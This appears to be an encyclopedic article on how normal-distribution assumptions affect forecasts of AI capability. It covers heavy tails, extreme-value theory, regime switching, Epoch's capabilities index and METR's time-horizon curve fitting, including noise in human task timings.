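# Thin-tailed statistical assumptions in forecasts of AI capability and risk

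## What thin tails, heavy tails and regime changes are

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) capability usually begin with a record of past test scores. The forecaster fits a smooth curve to the scores, extends it into the future, and treats the gap between each score and the curve (the residual) as random noise. The forecaster usually also assumes that the noise follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution, the bell curve, under which small deviations are common and very large ones are extremely rare. But the noise may produce large deviations much more often than a normal distribution would, which statisticians call a heavy tail. Or the process that generates the scores may change permanently (a regime change), so that the old curve no longer describes it.

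AI developers and governments rely on forecasts of AI capability and risk when they decide how often to test new models and how early to prepare safeguards. They therefore need to know how surprised to be when a model scores far above the trend. A forecaster who dismisses the score as a fluke will publish a very different forecast for the following year from one who redraws the trend through it, and the score alone is not enough to tell which of them is right.

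### Four distributions

A distribution is thin-tailed if its extreme values become rare at least as fast as an exponential curve falls, and heavy-tailed if they become rare more slowly than under any exponential. The normal distribution is thin-tailed. Its density is proportional to exp(−z²/2), where z is the number of standard deviations from the mean, so each further standard deviation reduces the density by a larger factor than the one before. About one result in 740 is more than three standard deviations above the mean, and about one in 3.5 million is more than five above.

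The Student-t distribution looks like a bell curve but has heavier tails. It arises, for example, when each piece of noise comes from a normal distribution whose variance itself varies at random from one observation to the next. A parameter called the degrees of freedom, ν, controls the tails: at large ν the Student-t is almost normal, and at small ν the chance of exceeding a high value x falls only like x^(−ν). With three degrees of freedom, and after rescaling so that the standard deviation is 1, the upper tail has a short exact formula:

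P(X > x) = 1/2 − (1/π) · [arctan x + x/(1 + x²)]

Three degrees of freedom is an illustrative choice, not an estimate for AI data. The comparison below is with a normal distribution of the same variance.

| Standard deviations above trend | Normal | Student-t, ν = 3 | Student-t chance ÷ normal chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 9.1% | 0.6 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.7% | 5 |
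| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.16% | about 5,600 |

In the top half of the table, out to two standard deviations, the Student-t produces fewer large results than the normal because more of its probability lies near the centre. A central 95% interval runs to ±1.96 standard deviations under the normal and ±1.84 under this Student-t, so a forecaster who publishes only a 95% range loses very little accuracy by assuming a normal distribution. The choice of distribution begins to matter at about three standard deviations and has a very large effect at five. If 20 new models get scores each year, a result beyond five standard deviations should turn up about once in 170,000 years under the normal and about once in 31 years under the Student-t.

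A forecaster who is 99% sure of the normal distribution and gives 1% to the Student-t should raise that 1% to about 5% after one result beyond three standard deviations. If the result is instead beyond five, the odds should be roughly 57 to 1 in favour of the Student-t, assuming those are the only two candidates. A very large deviation is therefore mostly evidence against the assumed noise distribution and only secondarily evidence about the model that produced it.

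A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm is normally distributed. Lognormal distributions arise when many independent factors multiply, just as normal distributions arise when many independent influences add up. The lognormal is heavy-tailed under the definition above, but its mean and variance are both finite.

The Pareto distribution, or power law, is heavier still. Above some minimum value m,

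P(X > x) = (m/x)^a

The exponent a is the tail index, and the smaller it is, the more common extremes are. Doubling x divides the probability of exceeding it by 2^a, however large x already is, so a Pareto quantity has no typical size. The tail index of a Student-t distribution is ν. Normal and lognormal distributions have no finite tail index because their tails eventually fall faster than any power of x.

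If the tail index is 2 or less, the variance is infinite, and if it is 1 or less, the mean is infinite too. Any actual sample still has a finite average, but *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* explains that this average is no guide to the next sample's, because occasionally a single enormous value dominates the rest. The paper's estimates imply a tail index of about 0.8 for the intensity of solar flares (no finite mean) and 1.3 for the population of US cities (a finite mean but no finite variance). Heavy tails also make the largest value grow faster with sample size. With a tail index of 2, a sample a hundred times larger has a largest value about ten times larger, whereas going from 100 normal draws to 10,000 raises the expected maximum only from 2.5 standard deviations to 3.9.

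Whether a tail is heavy depends on the scale of measurement. AI forecasters often work with the logarithm of a quantity such as the time horizon (the length of task that a model completes half the time). Normal noise in the logarithm becomes lognormal noise in hours, which is heavy-tailed, while Pareto noise in hours becomes exponential noise in the logarithm, which is thin-tailed. If a forecaster puts Student-t noise on the logarithm, the expected value in hours is infinite whatever the degrees of freedom, so only medians and other percentiles make sense as a forecast.

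### Two theorems about extremes

Extreme-value theory is the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample and extrapolates beyond them. Its first main result concerns maxima. Take the largest of n independent draws from one distribution, subtract a suitable constant and divide by another. If the outcome settles down to a stable, non-trivial distribution as n grows, that distribution must have the form

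G(x) = exp{ −[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) }

where μ sets the location, σ sets the scale and ξ (xi) sets the shape. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp{ −exp[−(x − μ)/σ] }. *Modelling non-stationary extremes of storm severity* (2020) credits the theorem to Fisher and Tippett (1928), Gnedenko (1943) and de Haan (1970).

The sign of ξ separates three types. A negative ξ gives the Weibull type, in which values have an upper limit; *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis* (2016) gives the uniform distribution as an example. A ξ of zero gives the Gumbel type, which includes the normal and the exponential. It also includes the lognormal, which is heavy-tailed, so ξ = 0 does not by itself establish a thin tail. A positive ξ gives the Fréchet type, which has a tail index of 1/ξ and includes the Pareto and the Student-t.

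The other main result concerns exceedances, the amounts by which observations pass a high threshold u. For nearly all familiar distributions, once u is high enough,

P(X > u + y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ_u)^(−1/ξ)

or exp(−y/σ_u) when ξ = 0. This is the generalized Pareto distribution. Belzile, Dutang and colleagues (2022), in *A modeler's guide to extreme value software*, give the relation σ_u = σ + ξ(u − μ), which is the easiest way to see what the shape parameter means. With a positive ξ the typical overshoot grows as the threshold rises, so the further out a value already is, the further it is likely to go. With ξ = 0 the overshoot stays the same size, and with a negative ξ it shrinks towards nothing at the ceiling. Take an overshoot of five times σ_u. Its chance is 0.7% at ξ = 0 and 5.3% at ξ = 1/3 (a tail index of 3), and at ξ = −0.2 it is zero.

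None of this assumes heavy tails. Pickands developed the threshold method in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics* (1975) under a condition that holds for all common continuous distributions, including thin-tailed ones. The analyst estimates ξ from the data, and the estimate can be zero or negative. Raw scores on a benchmark that runs from 0 to 100%, for example, have a ceiling, so their tail cannot be heavy. Because the method allows for thin tails, a generalized Pareto fit that shows a heavy tail is evidence about the data, subject to the error in ξ. Assuming a normal distribution rules out that finding in advance.

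In their basic form, the theorems assume independent draws from one unchanging distribution. AI scores rise over time, so the theorems apply at best to the residuals around a trend, and an error in the trend then distorts the estimate of the tail. The assumptions are more plausible when a tester draws many outputs from one fixed model, as in forecasts of rare harmful outputs. A threshold that is too low includes ordinary observations for which the approximation is poor, while one that is too high leaves almost no data to fit.

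### Four explanations of one surprising score

A heavy tail is only one reason why a model might land far above the line. Write the trend as

score = α + β · time + noise

and suppose that the fitted line rises 10 points a year, that the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, and that a new model arrives 6 points above the line. That is a three-standard-deviation surprise. At least four stories produce exactly the same gap on the day of release, and they part company afterwards.

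| Explanation | What happened | Gap on release | Average gap a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-tailed shock | The noise was unusually large, once | 6 | 0 |
| Level shift | α jumped by 6; the old rate continues | 6 | 6 |
| Slope change | β rose from 10 to 22 six months earlier | 6 | 18 |
| Trend estimated too low | β was 13 all along; the fit ended two years earlier | 6 | 9 |

Each explanation calls for a different correction to the forecast. After a heavy-tailed shock, the forecaster should widen the range and leave the trend line alone. After a level shift, the line should move up but keep its slope. After a slope change, the slope should change too, and the error from a wrong diagnosis grows with every further year. If the trend was estimated too low, nothing in the world has changed, and the forecaster should refit the line. This last explanation is easy to overlook, because a forecaster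 who has just seen a large residual tends to ask what happened recently. If it is correct, though, the residuals since the end of the fit should already have been drifting upward before the surprising model appeared. *Variable trends in economic time series* warns that regression can mislead badly when the trend itself varies, as it does in a level shift or a slope change.

The diagnosis is even harder because many charts of AI progress track the frontier, meaning the best score so far, which does not fall when the next model is ordinary. In the example, a one-off shock of 6 points on a line rising 10 points a year would hold the record for about seven months. During that time the frontier would look the same as after a level shift, at least until new models had time to beat the record. People can tell the two apart sooner by looking at the scores of all new models, including those that set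 no record.

### Switching between regimes

Economists met the same problem in national accounts, where growth seems to alternate between booms and recessions that nobody observes directly. Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, treated the regime as a hidden variable. In its simplest form the model is

growth in period t = μ(S_t) + noise

where the state S_t is, say, "slow" or "fast" and each state has its own mean growth μ. The state moves by fixed transition probabilities. If growth is slow now, it stays slow next period with probability p and turns fast with probability 1 − p; a separate probability q governs staying fast. Song and Woźniak (2020), in *Markov Switching*, call this limited memory, since only the present state affects the chances for the next one. A slow spell lasts 1/(1 − p) periods on average.

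Since the state is hidden, the analyst can only update a probability. Suppose that the slow regime adds 1 point per period and the fast regime adds 3, that the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and that p = 0.95 and q = 0.90. An analyst who is certain that growth has been slow then sees a gain of 3 points. The probability of the fast regime rises to 28%, from the 5% implied by the transition probabilities alone. A second gain of 3 points raises it to 75%, and a third to 94%. The first surprise therefore moves the forecast only part of the way toward fast growth. The speed of the adjustment depends heavily on p, but a series with one suspected switch contains very little information about p.

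Hamilton applied the method to postwar US output and estimated that a typical recession leaves output permanently 3% lower. A temporary change in slope thus leaves a lasting shift in level. Similarly, a burst of fast AI progress that later subsides would leave scores rising at their old rate from a higher level.

Regime switching can also produce heavy-looking tails from normal distributions. Suppose the noise is normal, with a standard deviation of 1 in calm periods (90% of the time) and 3 in turbulent periods (the other 10%). The overall variance is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8, so the overall standard deviation is 1.34. A result more than three of these standard deviations above the mean has a chance of 0.9%, and one more than five above has a chance of 0.13%. Either regime alone, measured against its own standard deviation, would give 0.13% and 0.00003%. The mixture's tail probabilities are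 close to those of the Student-t in the earlier table.

However, the mixture is still thin-tailed in the strict sense, because far enough out it falls as fast as the wider of its two bell curves. Beyond ten standard deviations, the Student-t has more than 500 times as much probability. Mixing regimes also doesn't always fatten the tails. If two regimes have the same spread and differ only in their means, the mixture has a higher kurtosis (a standard measure of tail weight) than a normal only when the rarer regime holds less than about 21% of the time. Regime switching also differs from independent heavy-tailed noise in its timing. Independent shocks don't help predict the next observation, while in a persistent regime surprises come in clusters. A histogram of residuals can't be used to distinguish these cases because it discards their order.

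### Why few data rarely settle the tail

AI forecasters mostly have too little data to tell which of these distributions fits. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, drew artificial samples from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential, and tested whether each sample was compatible with a power law. With about 100 observations or fewer, the test on average rejected none of the three, not even the thin-tailed exponential. They also examined 24 real data sets, from city sizes to deaths in terrorist attacks, that other researchers had thought followed power laws. Seventeen passed the power-law test, but the lognormal remained a possible fit for all but one of the 24, even though some of those data sets have hundreds of thousands of entries.

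The choice between two curves that fit the data equally well matters because the events of interest lie beyond the data. For example, a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 2 and a suitably chosen lognormal both put 10% of outcomes above 3.2 and 1% above 10. Between those points, the two tail probabilities never differ by more than about 13%, which is too little for a hundred observations to tell them apart. The chance of an outcome above 100 is 1 in 10,000 under the Pareto and about 1 in 200,000 under the lognormal. Above 1,000, the chances are 1 in a million and roughly 1 in 26 billion. Estimates of very large losses from AI depend on this kind of extrapolation.

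Extreme-value methods avoid the choice between named distributions, but their estimates are less precise. With 20 exceedances and a true ξ of zero, the usual large-sample formula gives a 95% interval of about ±0.44. The lower end implies a hard ceiling, and the upper end implies a tail index of 2.3, not far from 2, where the variance becomes infinite. Belzile and colleagues simulated 1,000 samples from a thin-tailed gamma distribution, with about 20 exceedances in each. In some samples the best fit was ξ = −1, the edge of the permitted range, where the fitted tail has constant density up to a maximum and none beyond it.

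Runchey, in *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, looked for AI data that could show whether jumps in capability follow a bell curve or a power law, and found none good enough. There are thousands of benchmark records, but the size of each improvement depends on how much room for improvement the benchmark had left. Training compute has doubled only 25 to 30 times since about 2010, and those doublings span more than one generation of model architecture. Ordinary users have noticed perhaps a dozen leaps, such as the release of ChatGPT, and there is no agreed unit for measuring their size.

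Runchey seems right about the data but goes too far in arguing that, if the jumps did follow a power law, fitting a curve to the trajectory would mean studying the wrong object. That depends on the tail index. If the index is 1 or below, the jumps have no finite average, and a long-run rate of progress means little. If it is above 1, the average exists and a trend line still estimates it, but the estimate improves more slowly as jumps accumulate. For independent jumps with a tail index of 1.5, halving the error in the estimated rate takes about eight times as many jumps, compared with four times as many if the jumps are normally distributed.

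## Turning test results into a capability score

To fit a trend to AI progress, a forecaster first has to choose a measure of capability. The forecaster starts with a table of which models passed which tests, and can convert it into the share of tests passed, an index that combines many benchmarks, or the length of task that a model can complete. The same new model can look like a modest improvement on one measure and a huge improvement on another. Each conversion also requires assumptions about noise, and several of these assumptions are thin-tailed.

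### One surprise in two units

Suppose a forecaster's median forecast for the time horizon of next year's best model is 12 hours, with normal noise on the logarithm and a standard deviation equal to a factor of 2. A horizon of 96 hours is three doublings higher, or three standard deviations, so the chance of at least 96 hours is about 1 in 740. In hours, the same forecast is lognormal, and therefore heavy-tailed, with a mean of 15.3 and a standard deviation of 12.0. Suppose another forecaster uses that mean and standard deviation but assumes normal noise in hours. Then 96 hours is 6.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the chance of reaching it falls to about 1 in 125 billion. This second forecast also assigns a 10% chance to a horizon below zero.

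Logarithms are therefore the sensible default for time horizons, and a forecaster who uses them has already allowed for large jumps in hours. It is still an open question whether the noise in the logarithm has heavier tails than a normal distribution.

Once a forecaster has settled on a distribution, the choice of unit doesn't affect the probability of crossing a fixed threshold, such as any model reaching 96 hours next year. Taking logarithms keeps outcomes in the same order, so the chance stays at 1 in 740. The unit does change the mean, the standard deviation and the number of standard deviations by which a result misses the forecast, so a report of a "five-sigma jump" means little unless it states the unit.

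### Epoch's index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to compare models that took different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Its core is one equation:

score(m, b) = σ( α_b · (C_m − D_b) ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here C_m is the capability of model m and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. The link function σ converts the gap between capability and difficulty into a score. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α_b determines how sharply scores rise with capability. When α_b is large, scores climb from near zero to near 100% over a narrow range of capability.

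Ho and colleagues fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They chose the values of C, D and α that minimise the sum of squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on large parameter values. Least squares is ideal when errors are normal and equally spread, so this choice introduces a thin-tailed assumption. Some scores come from outside Epoch, with test set-ups that vary between models, and a few could be badly off for reasons unrelated to capability. Such a score shifts a least-squares estimate more than it would shift one that allowed for heavy-tailed errors. No gap can exceed 100 percentage points, which limits the harm, but a model needs only four benchmark scores to enter the data set, and three good scores cannot easily offset a bad one.

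The zero and unit of the index are arbitrary. Adding a constant to every C and D doesn't change the predictions, and neither does doubling every C and D while halving every α. Ho and colleagues set the zero and unit by giving WinoGrande, an older, easy benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-5 scored 2.65 on that scale, which is about 150 on Epoch's rescaled, published index.

To make the numbers easier to interpret, they also fitted a conversion to METR's time horizons:

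horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 · C − 4.58)

The fit is good (R² = 0.85), but the exponential magnifies small errors. The ten best models in the paper lie within about 0.2 units of one another, and a difference of 0.2 units multiplies the horizon by 2.1.

The choice of link function also involves an assumption about tails. The choice hardly matters between about 20% and 80%, where most S-shaped curves are nearly straight, but it matters a great deal near the ends. The table compares two improvements, from 50% to 73% and from 99% to 99.9%, under three links. The Cauchy curve is a Student-t with one degree of freedom.

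| Link function | Gain from 99% to 99.9%, as a multiple of the gain from 50% to 73% |
|---|---|
| Normal | 1.2 |
| Logistic (used for the ECI) | 2.3 |
| Cauchy | about 325 |

Chess ratings moved from a normal to a logistic link because weak players beat strong ones more often than the normal curve predicted (Lewis, 2026, *General capability*). There is no comparable evidence from AI benchmarks. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight-line link cut off at 0 and 100%, and the two versions fit almost equally well (R² of 0.864 and 0.868). Scores near the extremes are too noisy to distinguish between them.

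### Rankings without intervals

Lewis's main and more radical argument is that no one has justified treating any measure of AI capability as an interval scale. On such a scale, one more unit of capability would always mean the same amount of improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. Without an interval scale, one can't say that AI is accelerating or that one release was a bigger leap than another.

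Judging ability from a test score takes two inferences, one from the score to whatever the test measures and another from that to the ability people care about. If both roughly preserve order, scores can be used to rank ability. A student who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test is probably better at maths than one who gets 4. That doesn't mean the first student is 50% better, because a claim about the size of the difference requires both inferences to be nearly exact.

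Lewis points out that the intervals on a capability index come from the link function, although index-makers appear to estimate them. The equation assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from shifting and stretching. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of capability levels, so any part of the scale could be stretched and any other squeezed and still fit the data.

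Lewis argues that capability is not proportional to time horizon, which looks like a safer measure because minutes have a true zero and a real unit. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the step between those two versions would exceed all the progress in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5. Lewis also shows that METR's horizon grows roughly exponentially with the plain share of METR's tasks that a model solves, doubling with about every six extra percentage points. This could be because the time a person needs grows exponentially with a task's difficulty, in which case steady gains in ability would produce exponential growth in the horizon.

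The damage from this is limited. The ECI correlates at about 0.97 with its own ranks, so a chart of model rankings looks much like a chart of index values. That is reassuring about the broad picture and any claim that depends only on order. It doesn't validate the intervals between values because, as Lewis says, almost any set of evenly spread values correlates that strongly with its ranks. Ranks would also make a poor axis, because a developer who split one large improvement into a hundred small releases would appear to have caused a burst of progress.

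An order-preserving transformation can turn any continuous distribution into a normal one. Designers of classical IQ tests do this by ranking the test-takers and assigning scores that follow a normal distribution. If the units of AI capability are equally conventional, then whether jumps in capability have heavy tails becomes an empirical question only when the forecaster names a unit that matters for its own sake. Lewis accepts this by recommending concrete questions. For example, "when will a model complete half of METR's eight-hour tasks?" has an answer regardless of what capability is.

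### METR's time-horizon model

METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon, which measures a task's length by the time humans typically take to complete it. The results below use a version of METR's test suite with 228 software tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. The tasks are 66 very short "software atomic actions" (SWAA), 157 longer tasks from the HCAST set, and five research-engineering problems from the RE-Bench set. METR times software engineers on the tasks and records the geometric mean of the successful times. Each model then attempts each task, typically eight times, and every attempt either passes or fails.

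For each model METR fits a logistic curve to the logarithm of task length t:

p(success) = σ( β · (log h − log t) )

The parameter h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope, which says how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses h and β for each model separately, to maximise a weighted log-likelihood:

Σ w · [ S · log p + (1 − S) · log(1 − p) ], where w = 1/√(family size)

S is the share of attempts that passed. The weights stop a large family from dominating: 16 similar tasks count as much as four unrelated ones. The length at which a model succeeds with any other probability p then follows from the same two numbers:

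p-horizon = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

which gives h at 50% and h · (1/4)^(1/β) at 80%. With a slope of 1 the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and with a slope of 0.6 it is a tenth. It is not a separate measurement. As METR (2026) acknowledged in a January note on the method's limitations, a model that gets better at its hardest tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the curve becomes flatter and two parameters cannot fit both ends.

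METR computes confidence intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap, which draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within each family, then attempts within each task, and refits the curve. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the fitted horizons form the interval. This step doesn't assume a normal distribution, so the intervals can be lopsided. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is 5.5 times the estimate, while the estimate is only 2.3 times the lower end, so the interval is skewed upward even on a log scale. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes this to the shortage of very long tasks, whose human times are also more often guesses, and to the best models now solving most of the suite. However, the bootstrap resamples only the tasks METR has, and it treats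 the human times as exact and the logistic curve as correct.

### When a capable model fails an easy task

As tasks become very short, METR's logistic curve puts the probability of success extremely close to 100%. Alexander Barry of METR describes this as a thin tail in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026). Real models, however, occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them.

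Such failures sharply lower the likelihood. A failure to which the curve gave a 20% chance lowers the log-likelihood by 1.6, but one with a predicted chance of 0.1% lowers it by 6.9. In Barry's example, the curve predicts 99.9% success on a group of tasks and the model achieves 90%. The curve's log-likelihood on those tasks is almost exactly what it would be if it had predicted 50% for every task. The fitting procedure avoids this penalty with a flatter slope, which raises the estimated 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one.

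To measure the distortion, Barry changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success and refitted the curve for Opus 4.6. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the edited results are strictly better than the real ones. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. Those figures imply the slope rose from about 0.6 to about 0.9. Among the models Barry examined, only Opus 4.6 showed a large drop at 50%, probably because its horizon is closest to the length of the longest tasks in the suite, which has none over 30 hours to constrain the curve.

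Lewis explains the same paradox differently, arguing that the short SWAA tasks separate strong models from weak ones less sharply than HCAST tasks do, so a single slope fitted to both has to be a compromise. Counting every short task as a success would remove the conflict and let the curve follow the steeper HCAST pattern. But if that were the main cause, leaving out the SWAA tasks should have a similar effect. Barry found that doing so moves the horizons by less than 10%, so the failures behind the paradox are more likely to be on short HCAST tasks.

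Barry then tried other curves and fitting methods:

- a logistic curve with one fixed slope for all models;
- a reliability ceiling, which multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995 and so always leaves some chance of a slip;
- a Cauchy curve, with extremely heavy tails;
- a Weibull survival curve, which treats failure like a death that becomes more likely the longer the task lasts;
- least-squares fits, in which one surprising failure has only a bounded effect;
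- non-parametric fits, such as local regression, monotone splines and rolling averages, which assume no particular formula.

For Opus 4.6, estimates of the 50% horizon vary by a factor of about 1.5, and estimates of the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Most alternatives lower the 50% horizon and raise the 80% horizon, and reasonable choices generally give estimates within METR's very wide confidence interval. Estimates for other models vary less.

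The calculations in this table show where the choice of curve would matter more. Every curve has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, close to METR's figures for Opus 4.6.

| Curve in log task length | Failure on a 1-minute task | Success on a 1,200-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.9% | 4.8% |
| Logistic | 2.0% | 6.1% |
| Cauchy | 8.0% | 11% |
| Weibull | 2.8% | 0.15% |

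METR can check the middle column because the suite has plenty of short tasks, but nothing in the suite can check the last column. That column covers about seven months of full-time work, and its predictions differ by a factor of more than 70. The upper end of the curve is the important part for anyone worried about what a model might occasionally manage on a very long project, and that part is assumed. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) discusses an even stricter assumption, that success decays exponentially with task length. The paper's fit then needs one fewer parameter per model, but the 80% horizon must be 32% of the 50% horizon for every model. METR's logistic fit for Opus 4.6 puts the ratio near 10%, though some of the alternative fits come closer to 32%.

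Barry tested the curves on unseen data by leaving out one task family at a time for each model, refitting the curve and predicting the results on the missing family. The logistic with a fixed slope did best on both measures of error. Local regression, the Weibull and most of the other logistic versions came close, while the Cauchy did not. So the thin tail is a real defect of METR's curve, but replacing it with a very heavy one did not improve the predictions. Estimating a separate slope for every model seems to have added more noise than information. With a common slope, a few odd failures by one model can no longer flatten its curve. The 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 is then a little over 8 hours, compared with more than 11 with the reliability ceiling alone.

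### Noise in the human times

METR's curve also treats task lengths as exact, although people vary widely in how long they take. Barry modelled each recorded time as the true length multiplied by lognormal noise. The logarithm of a single attempt has a standard deviation of 0.78, so about 80% of attempts fall within a factor of 3 of the true length, and averaging n attempts reduces the variance to 0.78²/n. For tasks with no successful human attempt, METR uses an expert's estimate. The logarithm of these estimates has a standard deviation of 1.05, so about 80% fall within a factor of 4 of the true length. METR relies on such estimates for 29% of the tasks. The lognormal passed Barry's checks reasonably well, so normal noise in the logarithm seems adequate here, at least within the range that a few attempts per task can test.

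Even well-behaved noise causes bias. The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those whose times are overestimates, so a model that solves them gets too much credit. Barry estimated the size of the effect with a method called SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation). It adds more noise to the task lengths on purpose, in amounts proportional to a multiplier λ, and refits the horizon on 200 noisy data sets at each level. It then fits the curve

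horizon with added noise / observed horizon = exp(b · λ)

and reads off the value at λ = −1, where the noise would be gone. The left-hand results below are worked back from the percentage changes that Barry reports.

| Method, for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours |
| Logistic with reliability ceiling | about 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours |
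| Weibull | about 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours |
| Logistic with fixed slope | about 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours |

After correction the four estimates nearly agree, so much of the apparent dispute about the right curve may have come from noise in the task lengths. But the correction extrapolates from data with more noise to data with none, and it is fragile. When Barry added as much noise as he thinks the data already contain, the horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes rose by 150%. He estimates that the correction lowers the best models' horizons by about 30%, though anything from zero to 60% is possible. Capping all task lengths at 8 hours, a cruder precaution, lowers recent 50% horizons by only 10 to 15%.

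The direction of the bias also depends on how the errors arise. If the logarithm of the recorded time is the logarithm of the true time plus an independent error (classical error), the fitted curve becomes too flat. If an expert gives several tasks the same round figure and their true lengths scatter around it (Berkson error), the slope is unaffected under the model in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026). METR's data probably contain both kinds, since most lengths come from timed attempts and the rest from estimates.

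However, noise cannot explain every flat curve. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), by Matthias Mertens and colleagues, covers labour-market tasks and finds a slope of 0.27 in size, compared with 1.08 in earlier work on time horizons. Mertens and colleagues started from the steeper slope and added simulated errors to the task durations. They reached 0.27 only when the median error was a factor of 5.5, an error they consider implausibly large. On most of those tasks, the time a human needs is a weak guide to whether an AI model will succeed.

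### Equal multiples, unequal steps

METR's straight line in log time implies that every tenfold increase in length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the line with a flexible curve f that can bend but never turn downward:

log-odds of success = α − β · f(log₂ t)

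Each model has its own ability α, but all models share the same β and f. The fitted f is close to straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take a person 30 minutes are barely harder for an AI model than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

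On held-out families, the curve had a better average score than the fixed-slope logistic under all 12 combinations of scoring rule and weighting. Most of the gain comes from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. For some of those models, the new estimates fall outside METR's published 95% intervals. The two curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the choice between them matters little at the current frontier. It matters more when interpreting the history of the trend, because a small gain in ability can carry a model across the flat stretch of the curve and greatly increase its horizon in minutes. On a chart, that jump could be mistaken for a change of regime.

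In another version of the model, Nguyen and Fithian gave each task its own difficulty, scattered around f. They also dropped the assumption that repeated attempts at a task are independent. If attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts by one model at one task should be all passes or all failures, but 83% are. Eight attempts at a task therefore provide much less information than eight separate tasks, and an analyst who treats them as independent will be too confident. METR partly avoids this mistake by bootstrapping over whole task families. Nguyen and Fithian still assume that the scatter in difficulty is normal, though its width varies with task length. Heavy-tailed difficulties, where a few short tasks are extremely hard for machines, could also produce the failures on easy tasks that METR's curve fits poorly.

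After rescaling, the abilities α from this model match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), better than the model's own horizons do. METR's numbers thus seem to work well as an index of ability but less well as literal lengths of time. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their index has no natural unit, whereas METR's chart shows hours on its axis, which readers naturally take literally.

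### Which tasks, and whose times

The choice of tasks matters more than any of these refinements. Barry considers it the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of 2 in either direction. When he kept only the private tasks, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model does unusually well on the five public RE-Bench problems among the 228 tasks. An earlier post, *how to game the metr plot*, counted only 14 tasks of between one and four hours in the December 2025 suite.

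The gaps are much larger outside the suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% horizons extrapolated from the ECI with figures that OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation, and 80% horizons are the most sensitive to the choice of curve. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, by Jonas Moss, argues that METR's 80% horizons are already off by an order of magnitude. But changing METR's curve moved the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2, so most of a 33-fold difference probably comes from the work being messier.

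METR has begun to extend its tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update adds tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks should help measure the upper end of the curve more precisely, but they don't guarantee that the straight line continues. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relation between human time and AI difficulty could become flat or steep again beyond the range tested so far, and that checks on a linear model would miss the change.

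Errors in the human times affect the trend in horizons less than they affect any single horizon. If every human time is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor, but the doubling time is unchanged. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this on METR's data in November by carrying the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. This widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

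Barry's noise correction gives a similar result. It lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36% and leaves models before Opus 4.5 almost unchanged, so the trend becomes less steep. Before the correction, the horizon doubles 7.5 times between GPT-4, at about 4 minutes, and Opus 4.6, at 719 minutes. The correction removes about 0.6 of those doublings, which makes the doubling time roughly 9% longer.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains that METR's recorded human times are too short because METR counts only successful attempts and pays a bonus to whoever finishes fastest. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, which would offset most of the noise correction for Opus 4.6.

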